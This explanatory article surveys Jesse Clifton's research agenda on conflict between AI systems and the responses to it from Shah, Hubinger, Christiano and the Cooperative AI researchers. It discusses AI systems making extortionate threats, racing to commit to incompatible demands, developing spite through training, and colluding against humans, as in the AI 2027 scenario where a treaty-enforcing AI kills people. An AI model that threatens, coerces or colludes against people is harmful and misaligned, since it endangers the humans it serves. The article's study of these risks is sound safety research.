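# Responses to Jesse Clifton's research agenda on conflict between AI systems

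## What Clifton proposed and who responded

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is a research agenda by Jesse Clifton on preventing catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems. Clifton wrote it at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), then part of the Effective Altruism Foundation. He posted it in instalments in December 2019 on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked discussion sites that host much of the public debate about AI safety. CLR's site dates the complete document to January 2020.

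CLR works to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering in cosmically significant amounts (CLR revised the exact definition after the agenda came out). Existential risks, or x-risks, are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's value. An existential catastrophe need not involve suffering on that scale, since a universe with nobody left in it would contain none. Clifton is concerned with transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to change the course of civilisation. He took the term from Holden Karnofsky, whose benchmark was a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

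### The agenda

CLR's central claim was that conflict is one of the most important, tractable and neglected sources of s-risk. It was especially concerned with threats. Someone who wants a concession from people who care about suffering can threaten to cause suffering, and a powerful AI system might be able to carry out such a threat on an enormous scale. CLR thought such threats might be among the largest sources of expected suffering, and it cited the Cold War as an example of how dangerous strategic threats have already been.

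Clifton wrote more broadly about "cooperation failures", which include destructive conflict, coercion and social dilemmas, where everyone does better if everyone cooperates but each party may have reason not to. Economists, political scientists and others have long studied such failures. Clifton thought AI called for new work partly because the losses from failed bargaining may grow with the parties' capabilities. He also expected machines to differ from people and states in how well they can commit to a course of action, modify themselves and model one another. He did not think the danger requires autonomous agents with their own goals, since humans using narrow but powerful AI tools could fail to cooperate in the same ways.

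Clifton divided the research into six areas. One, strategy and governance, covers who will hold TAI and which distributions of power are least dangerous. Clifton noted that scholars of international relations have questioned the first impression that a world with a single dominant actor is safer than a multipolar one, in which several independent actors hold powerful AI systems. Another area is credibility. A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have good reason to believe its maker will carry out, and AI systems that can read each other's source code might make commitments that humans cannot. In Clifton's example, which comes from the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, two programs play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program,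 so mutual cooperation is stable even though the game is never repeated.

The research on peaceful bargaining mechanisms is meant to find strategies that avoid destructive conflict and that each side prefers to fighting. It includes surrogate goals, which are harmless goals that an agent adopts so that others direct their threats at these instead of at what the agent really values. In the area of contemporary AI architectures, Clifton proposed studying cooperation failures in existing machine-learning systems, for instance by training agents on social dilemmas and seeing whether they learn to bargain as humans do. Another area, humans in the loop, covers how people who oversee or operate AI systems behave when those systems negotiate. The last area, the foundations of rational agency, is the most philosophical. It covers how agents with limited computing power should make decisions, and how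 they should treat correlations between their own choices and those of others they cannot causally affect.

### Why capable agents might fight

All this assumes that very capable systems could end up in conflict, which is not obvious. Clifton's later post *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* calls conflict "costly" when there is another outcome that all the agents involved would have preferred. Intelligent agents might be expected to find that outcome.

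The agenda illustrates the puzzle with a small model. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and war costs each side *c*. Fighting is worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. If they agree on *p*, they can instead hold a lottery with the same odds and award the whole territory to the winner. Each side has the same chance of getting the territory as it would in war, but saves *c*. Clifton adapted the example from the political scientist Robert Powell, who used it to argue against the idea that rational states fight because they cannot divide what they are fighting over. Rejecting that idea left two standard explanations from the study of war, private information and the difficulty of commitment. Clifton listed five explanations in a March 2021 overview of recent work at the Center on Long-Term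 Risk.

Private information about strength or resolve is the easiest to illustrate with numbers. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and war costs each side 10. If both countries give the first a 60% chance of winning, war is worth 50 to it and 30 to its rival, so both would do better with any division that gives them more than those amounts. But suppose each country, based on what it knows about its own army, thinks it has a 70% chance. Then each expects 60 from fighting, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. They can't simply share what they know, because a weak country gains by pretending to be strong. Some may even fight to prove their resolve. In the part of the agenda on bargaining, which appeared on the forums under the Effective Altruism Foundation's name, Clifton drew on a formal result by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay about this situation. Under their assumptions, a peaceful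 settlement exists only if war is costly enough, because the settlement has to give each side what its strongest possible version would expect to win by fighting.

Inability to commit is a separate obstacle, and it remains even when neither side has private information. Clifton's example is the Peloponnesian War, on the interpretation that Sparta fought to stop Athens from growing more powerful. Athens could have promised to leave Sparta alone, but nothing would have made it keep that promise once it was stronger, so it made sense for Sparta to fight while it still could.

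Conflict can also start when one party misreads another's action. Parties often keep the peace by threatening to punish any breach, but this works only as well as they can tell a breach from a false alarm. Clifton cited Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of an American missile launch to be false. If Petrov had believed it, the Soviet Union might have retaliated for an attack that never happened.

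The agenda models incompatible commitments with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. In its version, each scores 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1, and if neither does, both lose 10. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel will win, provided that the other driver can still steer. Clifton took from Daniel Kokotajlo the worry that AI systems or their overseers will enter a "commitment race", hurrying to commit to threats before their rivals do, until two of them have committed to demands that cannot both be met. It is unclear whether openness would help. A country that watches its rival closely may spot a doomsday device under construction, but being watched also gives a driver more reason to throw out the steering wheel, since the other driver will see it happen.

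The last item on the list is that an agent may have no interest in a mutually beneficial agreement, or may even want to harm the other side. Clifton pointed to evolutionary explanations of human spite, one of which is that harming others can be an advantage when success depends on relative fitness. Some ways of training AI might also favor spite. If developers keep whichever system scores highest against its competitors, a system can gain as much by lowering a competitor's score as by raising its own.

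The distinction matters for alignment. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants, where the principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Clifton argued that two systems, each aligned to its own principal, could still reach catastrophic conflict through private information, inability to commit, misread actions or incompatible commitments, as humans have throughout history. Among the causes of conflict, only indifference to agreement or a wish to do harm might count as a failure of alignment. If he is right, solving alignment would leave much of the danger in place. He acknowledged that "some very smart people disagree" and wrote that a thorough argument was beyond the scope of his overview.

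### Publication and response

Clifton wrote the agenda mainly for people in AI safety and strategy, and secondarily for academics in neighbouring fields. Its most visible reader was Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who edited the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new work in the field. A contributor to the newsletter summarised the agenda, and Shah added an opinion on who had good reason to work on it. He reworded part of that opinion after someone objected in the comments.

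Otherwise the comment threads were short. By about 2022 the first four instalments had some twenty comments in total, including replies from Clifton's side. Many concerned details. One reader noticed that the agenda's version of Chicken fails its own formal test for a social dilemma. The test requires twice the payoff from mutual cooperation to exceed the combined payoffs when one player cooperates and the other defects, but in this game both are zero. Another reader asked whether a cross-reference pointed to the right footnote. A few comments were more substantive. One reader doubted whether Clifton had shown that commitment matters more than the divisibility of the stakes. Clifton answered that a state expecting to lose relative power may prefer war now to a settlement that its rival will later be strong enough to break, and he promised to make the text clearer.

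On 2 April 2020, Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, addressed the narrower question of how AI systems built by different principals might fail to coordinate even if those principals had agreed on what would be fair. This drew a longer and more technical exchange, chiefly with Shah and the researcher Michael Dennis. In December 2020, Allan Dafoe and colleagues published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). Cooperative AI is research on helping AI systems and people achieve joint gains, usually taking their preferences as given. Dafoe and colleagues approached it from a perspective shaped by deep learning and reinforcement learning. Their paper overlaps with Clifton's agenda but does not respond to it. In the March 2021 overview, Clifton cited it as related work with motives other than s-risk. The overview received one comment, about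 a year later.

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, September 2022) was the most direct attempt to answer doubts about this kind of research. Its three posts set out the conditions under which work aimed specifically at conflict involving artificial general intelligence (AGI) would add something to work on alignment. It received little public discussion. Three years later, the Alignment Forum's index of the posts by Clifton and colleagues showed no comments on any of them. On LessWrong, one reader of the introduction suggested a wording with fewer negations.

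A reader later asked whether the agenda was still current. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now has a note at the top of the document directing readers to another page for its research priorities. But part of the programme continues in a newer CLR agenda on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off, however the bargaining would have gone without the change.

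Clifton later directed CLR and stepped down in January 2025. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), he explained that he had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless" about whether efforts to reduce s-risk lower or raise expected suffering. CLR's other conceptual researchers had come to a similar view, but the remaining staff and the board had not. He announced that he would divide his time between CLR and the grantmaker Polaris Ventures, where he would lead on animal welfare grants. One commenter on the announcement credited the 2019 agenda with laying the groundwork for years of research.

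There is too little evidence to attribute the quiet reception to either indifference or tacit agreement. Much of the criticism probably took place in private. In the introduction to *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* Clifton and his co-authors thanked sixteen people, including Dafoe and Kokotajlo, for comments on drafts, and another four, including Evan Hubinger, Richard Ngo and Carl Shulman, for comments on a related draft. Those comments are not public. The 2022 posts are also demanding, since they assume intermediate game theory. The threads contain a handful of careful readers' reasons for hesitating and Clifton's replies, but they don't show how many alignment researchers shared those reasons. Other people's objections to similar work are also useful, though they did not always address Clifton's claims.

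Readers disagreed with Clifton, and with one another, on three questions. The first was whether the case for the agenda depends on prioritizing suffering over other ways the future could go wrong. The second was whether conflict needs its own research, or whether aligned or sufficiently capable AI systems would avoid it anyway. The third was whether anyone can do useful work on the problem now, before the AI systems involved exist.

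## Does the case depend on giving priority to suffering?

Rohin Shah thought the case for the agenda largely depends on giving priority to suffering. In his newsletter opinion on the agenda, he wrote that an amoral AI system, one that doesn't care about people, might well bring about a world without them. But he would have been surprised if it found their suffering more useful than their absence, and he saw little reason to expect an immoral system that wanted them to suffer. He therefore saw few plausible routes to an s-risk, and thought the most likely were conflict and the carrying out of threats. A threat to hurt people can be useful even to a system that is indifferent to them.

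Shah concluded that the agenda makes sense for people with a suffering-focused ethics, in which s-risks are far worse than x-risks. For people who think s-risks are worse, but not far worse, he expected other safety research to achieve more. He thought an AI that does not care about people was a more likely failure, and one that technical work could more easily address.

Shah gave no figures, but a made-up example shows how much the conclusion depends on the weight given to suffering. Suppose that extinction caused by an indifferent AI is 100 times as likely as a conflict that causes astronomical suffering. Someone who considers the conflict 10 times as bad as extinction should still expect 10 times as much harm from the indifferent AI. Someone who considers it 10,000 times as bad should expect 100 times as much harm from the conflict. So a person can care a great deal about suffering and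 still agree with Shah.

Flo, who summarised the agenda for the same issue, was more enthusiastic. Flo worried more about AI systems that meet situations unlike their training and then resist correction, but thought extortion could plausibly play an important part in the worst outcomes. Flo also expected work on cooperation to be useful in a wide range of scenarios and under most value systems.

A commenter objected to Shah's conclusion on narrower grounds. Many proposals for making AI safe keep a human in the loop. In debate, for example, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Designers of such schemes might want to know when people come to believe an AI system's commitments, which is one of the agenda's questions, and the answer matters under nearly any ethical view. Shah replied that he still wouldn't recommend working on those parts of the agenda, because they seemed "decidedly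 less impactful" than other options. But he agreed that he had made the agenda sound useless for anything except s-risks, which he did not believe. He changed his text to say that other *technical* safety research would have more impact, since it could target the indifferent AI more directly. He added that he could imagine the agenda being "quite important" for strategy research, though he was far from an expert on that.

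Giving priority to suffering may not be enough to justify the agenda either. In a LessWrong discussion of s-risks, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that even a negative utilitarian, who aims only to minimise suffering, should care about little besides suffering that someone deliberately optimises for. The best direct intervention he could think of was to make civilisation less vulnerable to extortion, but he thought alignment work was a better use of effort because the extortion problem could wait unless alignment failed. He was more attracted to further thinking about s-risks and how to reduce them. Christiano was not addressing Clifton's agenda, but his comment shows that someone could accept the agenda's ethical premise and still put alignment first.

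### What counts as an s-risk

The agenda originally defined s-risks as events that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), the text of a conference talk, had given a similar definition but specified "severe" suffering. Two readers pointed out that fairly ordinary futures would meet the agenda's definition.

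One reader imagined humanity settling many planets and making each a rough copy of Earth, as in 1950s science fiction. If each planet had about as much suffering as Earth has now, the total would be astronomical. The reader thought this outcome would be much worse than the best humanity could do, but wasn't convinced it would be unacceptable. If such a future counts as an s-risk, it is hard to tell how the aim of preventing s-risks should shape research on conflict.

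The other reader was answering Shah's claim that there are few plausible paths to s-risks. The reader's example was an intergalactic civilisation that spends 0.01% of its resources on programs that contain suffering, such as simulations of nature or extremely realistic video games. Because the civilisation is so large, these programs would contain more suffering than there has been in Earth's history. This could happen without anyone making threats. Shah accepted the point and said he should have written about "the biggest kinds of s-risks", those with widespread optimisation for suffering.

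The same reader suggested that s-risks might matter even under a narrower definition, because they could be unusually easy to reduce. If most people have only a weak desire for a small amount of computation that involves suffering, a small group that strongly opposes it might persuade them to give it up. This would be a reason to work on s-risks, but it favours advocacy over research on bargaining.

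Someone from the Effective Altruism Foundation replied to the first reader that the organisation was already reconsidering the definition. The agenda now defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", with significance judged relative to expected future suffering. A footnote restricts the comparison to suffering that people can influence. Without this restriction, even an enormous disaster might seem insignificant if the universe contained vast suffering that nobody could influence.

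The change helps with both cases, but only on some forecasts. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an ordinary large civilisation with 100 units of suffering, and a 1% chance of a catastrophic conflict with 100,000. Expected suffering is then 50 + 1,000 = 1,050 units. The conflict would cause about 95 times that amount, and the ordinary civilisation less than a tenth. But if the chance of the conflict is only one in 100,000, expected suffering falls to 51 units, and the ordinary civilisation would contain about twice that. It would then be an s-risk under the new definition too. People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe may therefore disagree about which futures are s-risks, even if they agree on what each future would contain. CLR also set no threshold for "significant".

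In a later fundraising appeal, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2023) came closer to what Shah had in mind, describing s-risks as scenarios where "a significant fraction of future sentient beings" are locked into intense misery. A civilisation that used 0.01% of its resources for suffering would probably not qualify. The many copies of Earth might still qualify for someone who thinks a large share of Earth's animals live in misery. But narrowing the term also makes s-risks rarer, which strengthens Shah's argument for people who do not give suffering special priority.

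### The broader case

The reader who had imagined the many Earths also asked Clifton whether a focus on s-risks leads to different technical goals. The reader saw no sign of this in the agenda's six headings, but did see a possible drawback for governance. Cooperation there is easiest if nobody has a reason to exclude anyone, and an explicit ethical aim might exclude potential partners, such as a TAI developer who eats meat and wants factory farming to spread to the stars. The reader also noted that all alignment work assumes some ethical goal, and that being open about it might make the research simpler.

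Clifton answered that a focus on suffering "definitely" changes which problems in AI safety take priority. He said it also draws attention to the possible downsides of some alignment work, such as a "near miss", in which an attempt to align AI with human values goes slightly wrong and produces something very bad. However, he had tried to choose directions for the agenda that were especially important for s-risks and also valuable to people with other priorities.

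He set out some of those reasons in March 2021 in *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk. Conflict could itself be an existential catastrophe, make other existential catastrophes more likely, or waste so many resources that civilisation falls far short of what it could have achieved. Clifton thought these reasons might make the work extremely valuable even to someone who didn't care at all about reducing suffering. Shah's first opinion had largely overlooked them, treating conflict mainly as a route to s-risks. Still, Clifton conceded that the work is "more clearly important by downside-focused lights", meaning on views that prioritise preventing the worst outcomes. He and Shah therefore disagreed less about whether that priority matters than about how valuable the work is without it.

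CLR's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* makes a similar concession about s-risks in general. It acknowledges that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, which limits the value of preventing them for anyone who expects the long-run future to be very good. CLR counters that hardly anyone works on s-risks, so one more person may achieve a lot. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* uses this argument to call reducing s-risks a plausible priority for many value systems. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022*, CLR also sought donations from people interested in Cooperative AI or in "generally important longtermist topics".

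At least one sceptic of suffering-focused ethics assessed Clifton's research on grounds that do not depend on how much suffering matters. A review of AI safety organisations, written for donors in December 2020, called suffering-focused ethics "a quite misguided view", though one that CLR seemed to approach thoughtfully. The review did not discuss the agenda, but it did describe Clifton's paper on equilibrium selection from the same year. The reviewer considered it well known that several equilibria may be possible, and thought the paper's contribution was to show how different prior beliefs could lead agents into a very bad one, for example if the Saxons wrongly believed that the Vikings were bluffing.

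### Comparison with Cooperative AI

If the agenda's questions are valuable on other grounds, people who don't share Clifton's concern about s-risks should also have reasons to ask them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* is a partial test of this. It opens with examples of everyday and global problems, mainly self-driving cars and pandemic preparation. It aims to help people and machines improve their joint welfare, and its stated motives do not include s-risks.

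| Topic | Clifton's agenda | *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Private information as a cause of conflict; whether trained agents bargain like humans | Predicting others' behaviour; learning their preferences and beliefs |
| Communication | No separate research area; considers incentives to misrepresent strength | Shared vocabulary, limited bandwidth, delays, teaching and deception |
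| Commitment | Agents that can read each other's source code; incompatible commitments | Contracts, reputation, delegation and trusted hardware |
| Institutions | Governance of TAI and the distribution of power | Norms, voting, auctions and reputation systems |
| Threats | A central concern | A possible harmful by-product of research on cooperation |
| Surrogate goals | Proposed as a protection against threats | Absent |
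| Decision theory | A research area, including agents with limited computing power | Brief mention of superrationality and program equilibrium |
| Acausal reasoning | Included under the foundations of rational agency | No separate treatment |

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* mentions decision theory only briefly, listing program equilibrium and superrationality as solution concepts that require a lot of mutual understanding. Both ideas are prominent in Clifton's agenda. Program equilibrium is the idea behind Tennenholtz's example of two programs that cooperate if their code is identical. Superrationality is the idea that agents who reason alike should expect to choose alike, and can cooperate for that reason.

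Dafoe and colleagues use the game of Chicken, as Clifton does, but they draw a different lesson from it. They use it to show how commitment can help. If one driver credibly commits to going straight, the other's best response is to swerve, and they avoid a crash. Clifton was more worried that both drivers would commit. The payoffs reflect this difference in emphasis. Compared with both drivers swerving, a crash lowers each driver's payoff by twice as much as winning would raise it in the 2020 paper, and by ten times as much in Clifton's version. Dafoe and colleagues did recognise the danger of simultaneous commitments, and noted that it is smaller when the players move one after the other.

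The same contrast appears in their treatment of threats. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that many skills useful for cooperation are also useful for coercion. An agent that understands others can find their weaknesses, and one that can make credible promises can make credible threats. But they propose that broad improvements in cooperative ability will usually do more good than harm, because gains in cooperation add up. When both sides get better at coercion, the gains tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who train equally hard keep roughly the same chances against each other. Dafoe and colleagues admit that this argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive capabilities they rely on deterrence, and point out that the leaders who held nuclear weapons became less aggressive, so the weapons did not make the world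 more destructive.

CLR, by contrast, cited the Cold War as a warning about strategic threats. The two readings are compatible, since deterrence can prevent much violence while leaving a small chance of disaster. But someone who gives priority to the worst outcomes will care more about that small chance. This helps explain why Clifton proposed surrogate goals, which are meant to limit the damage when a threat is carried out, while Dafoe and colleagues concentrated on joint gains. Dafoe and colleagues also suggested building tests of how inclined AI agents are to use coercion, however.

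The overlap between Clifton's agenda and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* does not show that the agenda inspired the later paper. The paper does not cite Clifton. Its footnote about an AI safety research agenda that deals partly with cooperation refers to a 2020 document by Andrew Critch and David Krueger on existential safety. According to the paper, its first draft dates from August 2019, four months before Clifton posted his agenda. Both documents draw on Powell's work on war and Tennenholtz's on programs, and shared sources like these could explain much of the similarity. The paper's acknowledgments include Shah, which suggests some contact between the two groups of readers but does not show where particular ideas came from.

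Shah later discussed a short article by Dafoe and colleagues in issue 150 of the Alignment Newsletter and described three ways Cooperative AI might reduce x-risk. AI systems that cooperate well with any kind of agent should be less likely to end up in conflicts, bargaining failures or commitment races. Systems that cooperate well with humans in particular should be easier to align with their principals, and should also work better with other people. Systems that help others cooperate could reduce dangers such as nuclear war, biological risks and climate change. Shah was most optimistic about this last possibility because it offered the most room for improvement, and he considered the other two almost special cases of it.

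The first of these routes covers much of what Clifton wanted to study, and Shah referred readers to the issue summarising Clifton's agenda for an explanation of bargaining failures. He now explicitly counted avoiding conflict as a benefit for x-risk, which his original opinion had not done. His priorities may not have changed, though, since he had never called the agenda worthless and did not say in issue 150 that work on conflict between AI systems should take precedence over other technical safety research. His preference for helping others cooperate would also steer research away from the threats that most concerned CLR.

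### Shared staff and later work

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a non-profit that funds cooperative AI research, shared some staff with CLR, including Clifton. In 2022 a survey of technical alignment research described the two organisations together, and Clifton asked for a clearer distinction between them. He wrote that CAIF did not focus on s-risks and had no formal affiliation with CLR beyond the shared staff. Its mission was much broader than CLR's: to make advanced AI better at cooperating, for everyone's benefit. The people who founded and led it worried about several kinds of catastrophe that AI might cause.

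Clifton also objected to describing either organisation's scope as "foundational game theory research". He expected most of CAIF's money and staff time to go to machine learning, with some support for the social and natural sciences. Several CLR researchers did work on the foundations of game theory and decision theory, but others studied AI forecasting or the risks from malevolent people. Much of CLR's recent work on cooperation used more conventional models of AI. Clifton acknowledged that CLR's public writing could give a different impression because much of that work was still unpublished. The survey's authors revised their section on CLR.

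CAIF shows that people can organise and fund research on cooperation without making s-risks their main concern. But because it shared staff with CLR, it is weaker evidence of independent interest in Clifton's questions than an unconnected organisation would be.

The clearest example of the broader case is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report published by CAIF, with Clifton among its organisers. The report argued from systems already in use or close to it. Groups of AI agents were trading assets worth millions of dollars and recommending actions to military commanders, and Hammond and colleagues expected similar systems to spread to energy, transport and other critical infrastructure. They aimed to ground the risks in real events, earlier research and new experiments wherever possible. In the introduction, they argued for urgent work without relying on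 s-risks.

Many of the agenda's topics reappear in the report. Hammond and colleagues divided failures into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should compete. Under conflict they listed social dilemmas, military uses, and coercion and extortion. They wrote that private information and commitment problems make failures more likely, and suggested limiting agents' power to commit as one response to commitment problems. They also included evidential reasoning, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. This is close to the acausal reasoning in Clifton's agenda. Surrogate goals do not appear in the report's overview of research directions.

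The report has 44 authors, who do not necessarily agree with every claim in it. They include Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson, who had co-written *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, and Caspar Oesterheld, who helped develop surrogate goals at CLR. People from both traditions could therefore agree to study conflict between AI systems because of near-term risks. Their agreement does not settle Shah's original question of how valuable this research is compared with other AI safety work.

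## Would aligned or highly capable AI systems avoid conflict anyway?

Someone can agree that conflict between powerful AI systems would be terrible and still see no need for research on it, because the systems might be capable enough to avoid conflict, or alignment research might prevent it anyway. Alignment researchers have made four arguments of this kind, though not all of them in response to Clifton.

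### Would capable systems find a deal?

The first argument is the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", which holds that sufficiently advanced AI will be "extremely capable at cooperating with other advanced AIs". Allan Dafoe coined the term in private correspondence that Clifton and his co-authors later cited, though Dafoe did not necessarily believe the hypothesis.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton described how AI systems might avoid costly conflict in ways people cannot. Two countries that are each too confident of winning could settle if they inspected each other's armies, but inspections reveal weaknesses. Two AI systems could instead make copies of themselves, let the copies examine each other, and have them report back only what the negotiators need for a deal. They could also make a treaty binding by building a joint successor whose goal is to carry it out.

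In a separate forum discussion, one commenter expected AI systems to coordinate against humans, citing how hunter-gatherers can gang up on a tiger, farming societies can send professional soldiers against raiders, and European powers divided up other continents while constantly fighting one another. Someone replied that all these groups had coordinated against outsiders without achieving peace among themselves, perhaps because more capable groups live in a bigger world with harder problems. So the examples are some evidence that AI systems could combine against people, but weaker evidence that they would leave each other alone.

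Clifton gave three reasons why even very capable systems might fight. First, a system that stops early on to redesign itself so that others can inspect it may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Second, if AI systems can start a destructive war some years before they can design trustworthy successors, they may be little better than humans at avoiding one in the meantime. Third, how hard a vast AI civilisation would fight may depend on so many details that a rival could find out only by running computationally demanding simulations of it, and even then the rival might not be sure it had been shown the real civilisation.

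The first two reasons apply only during a transitional period, so someone who expects that period to be short or peaceful can disregard them. The third could apply indefinitely, but it is the most speculative.

Inspection does not prevent two systems from making incompatible commitments, because each may have to decide what to demand before it knows what the other has committed to. Clifton suggested that they could prepare fallback procedures, so that if their first commitments clash, they move to a second round of bargaining, and then to a third. This helps only if both have prepared compatible fallbacks.

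Some forecasters expect AI systems to make deals. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote, the American and Chinese superintelligences jointly design a new AI to enforce a treaty between them. Clifton's worry about commitment races also comes from Kokotajlo, so a person can take that worry seriously and still find a deal plausible. The deal is a disaster for humans, whom the new AI eventually kills. Clifton and his co-authors acknowledged that making AI systems better at cooperating might help them collude against people, but left that problem out of their analysis.

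### Near-identical systems

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that advanced AI systems would probably be very similar. He expected competitors to copy the first developer's methods, including its approach to alignment. The resulting systems might even share nearly all their weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Hubinger concluded that they would coordinate easily, which made both x-risks from coordination failure and s-risks from bargaining failure relatively unlikely.

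Clifton agreed that similarity between AI systems should reduce the risk of bargaining failure, but he wasn't sure by how much. Systems with similar designs might find it easier to verify things about each other, which would reduce problems caused by private information and make promises more credible. But it would also make threats more credible, which might encourage systems to commit to carrying them out. Similar systems would tend to start with similar expectations and ideas of a fair bargain, but their owners might tune them separately to represent different interests, which could bring back the differences that lead to conflict. Clifton had no strong view on how large those differences would be.

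It also matters when developers add safeguards, because some, such as surrogate goals, may work only if every bargainer uses them. If developers build a safeguard into the shared design, every system gets it, but once the systems have diverged, the developers have to agree to adopt it.

Hubinger replied that separate tuning would turn the problem into bargaining between humans who have AI assistants. He expected this to go much better than bargaining between humans and a misaligned AI, because he didn't expect humans to carry out "crazy threats" to the same extent. He thought most of the bargaining risk came from a coalition of humans and aligned AI facing a misaligned AI, which wouldn't happen if systems were all aligned or all misaligned.

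Clifton had also raised the possibility that all the systems are misaligned. If every developer uses a design that tends to pick up unintended goals in training, the systems could end up with different unintended goals and might fight one another. Hubinger at first thought this referred to several competing goal-seekers inside one system, which he considered unlikely. After another commenter explained what Clifton had probably meant, Hubinger still had doubts, because he expected similar training to produce similar unintended goals.

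Another reader objected to Hubinger's argument that humans are structurally very similar and still fail to bargain. Even identical systems can come into conflict if their goals refer to themselves or to their owners. For example, if two countries each tell a copy of the same program to get the same territory for them, the copies have incompatible goals. Hubinger accepted that aligned systems would have goals of this kind if their users did. He still thought AI systems would be much more alike than humans are, and that bargaining between different groups of humans and aligned AI would be less dangerous than bargaining with a misaligned AI.

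This narrows the disagreement considerably. The reader had in mind the kind of danger that arises when people control nuclear weapons, and agreed that misaligned AI would make it worse. Hubinger gave reasons to expect bargaining between human-led coalitions to be safer, but none to think it would be safe. A commenter who favoured his view compared AI systems to Second World War fighter planes, which had much the same design on every side. Those planes were built to shoot one another down, so the comparison also shows that similar designs matter little when the people in charge have opposing aims.

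### Leaving the problem to later systems

The third argument is that work on preventing conflict can wait, because if researchers first build aligned assistants smarter than themselves, those assistants can figure out how to make later systems cooperate.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's March 2021 overview, Clifton agreed that superintelligent agents will often find ways to cooperate because cooperation is useful, and that people with aligned superhuman assistants will be better placed to work on the problem. But he gave five reasons to start working on it now.

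Alignment may fail early, in which case the helpful assistants would never exist. People would then want the misaligned systems at least to avoid the worst behaviour, such as making threats or wanting to cause suffering, but they would need to have prepared for that beforehand.

If the first systems are instead aligned, those that belong to different principals will have to bargain over the design of their successors, so they will immediately face the problem they were supposed to solve. Clifton wanted to understand bargaining well enough to be confident that early decisions would not rule out good agreements later.

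Clifton's third reason was that developers may never build limited, helpful systems first. They might be able to go straight to very capable ones, and competition might push them to do so even if the slower route is safer. His fourth was that such systems may exist but have too little time to help, because they too are in a fast-moving competition. And if bargaining failures are hard to prevent, it would be useful to know now, because that affects how much is likely to be lost in a world with many powerful AI systems and whether such a world is likely to last.

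The second reason is the strongest answer to the argument, since it applies even if alignment succeeds. One of Critch's readers called for more research but thought it plausible that solving alignment would be enough. The reader argued that people could ask an aligned but uncooperative AI to design a cooperative one, and that uncooperative systems would have reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance that their peers would do the same. Whether a small chance is enough depends on how much a system would lose by changing. If a deal is worth 100 to a system and it loses 1 by redesigning itself, it should do so when it thinks its rival is more than 1% likely to reciprocate. If the redesign takes months in which a rival might overtake it, and that risk is as bad as losing 60, the chance has to be above 60%. Early competition could therefore prevent a change that all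 the systems would welcome.

Stefan Torges, also of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), considered why bargaining problems might persist even between aligned superintelligent agents in CLR's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021). He thought developers were better positioned to coordinate on a solution than the more far-sighted AI systems that would succeed them, though developers might not manage it. They could build separate systems designed to be compatible, or a single joint system. Torges thought the joint system seemed better for the world, but found at least weak reasons for developers to prefer separate ones.

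Paul Christiano made a version of the case for waiting when Filan (2021) interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. He expected AI to speed up history so much that changes which once took centuries would take a few years, and one of those changes might be a destructive war. It would look to people living now as if AI had started the war, but the AI systems would have been through many generations of change by then, and the war would be another coordination problem their civilisation had failed to solve. Christiano compared blaming such a war on AI to blaming nuclear war on the industrial revolution, and said such risks were "kind of not our risks to deal with".

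Christiano distinguished risks in the distant future from risks in the early transition, when AI systems are not yet competent enough to do much about the danger and humans must do most of the work. He was not discussing Clifton's agenda, but his argument counts against working now on wars in the distant future. It has less force against working on bargains that the first powerful systems might lock in, because Clifton's reasons for starting now mostly concern the early period.

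### Christiano's objection to Critch

Christiano also made the fourth argument, in replies to Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) ranked fields of AI research by how much they could help humanity survive. He thought further work on alignment was generally less helpful than work on how multiple people and AI systems would get along. One field he favoured was computational social choice, which studies how algorithms can combine many people's preferences.

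Christiano answered that if each AI system did what its user wanted, there were obvious ways to handle the rest. Firms and governments could use aligned AI as they use other tools, and AI systems representing individuals could take part in markets and democracies. He thought improving the relevant institutions in anticipation of AI was one of the best things anyone could do for the world. But he expected that this work would mostly not look like AI research, and he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

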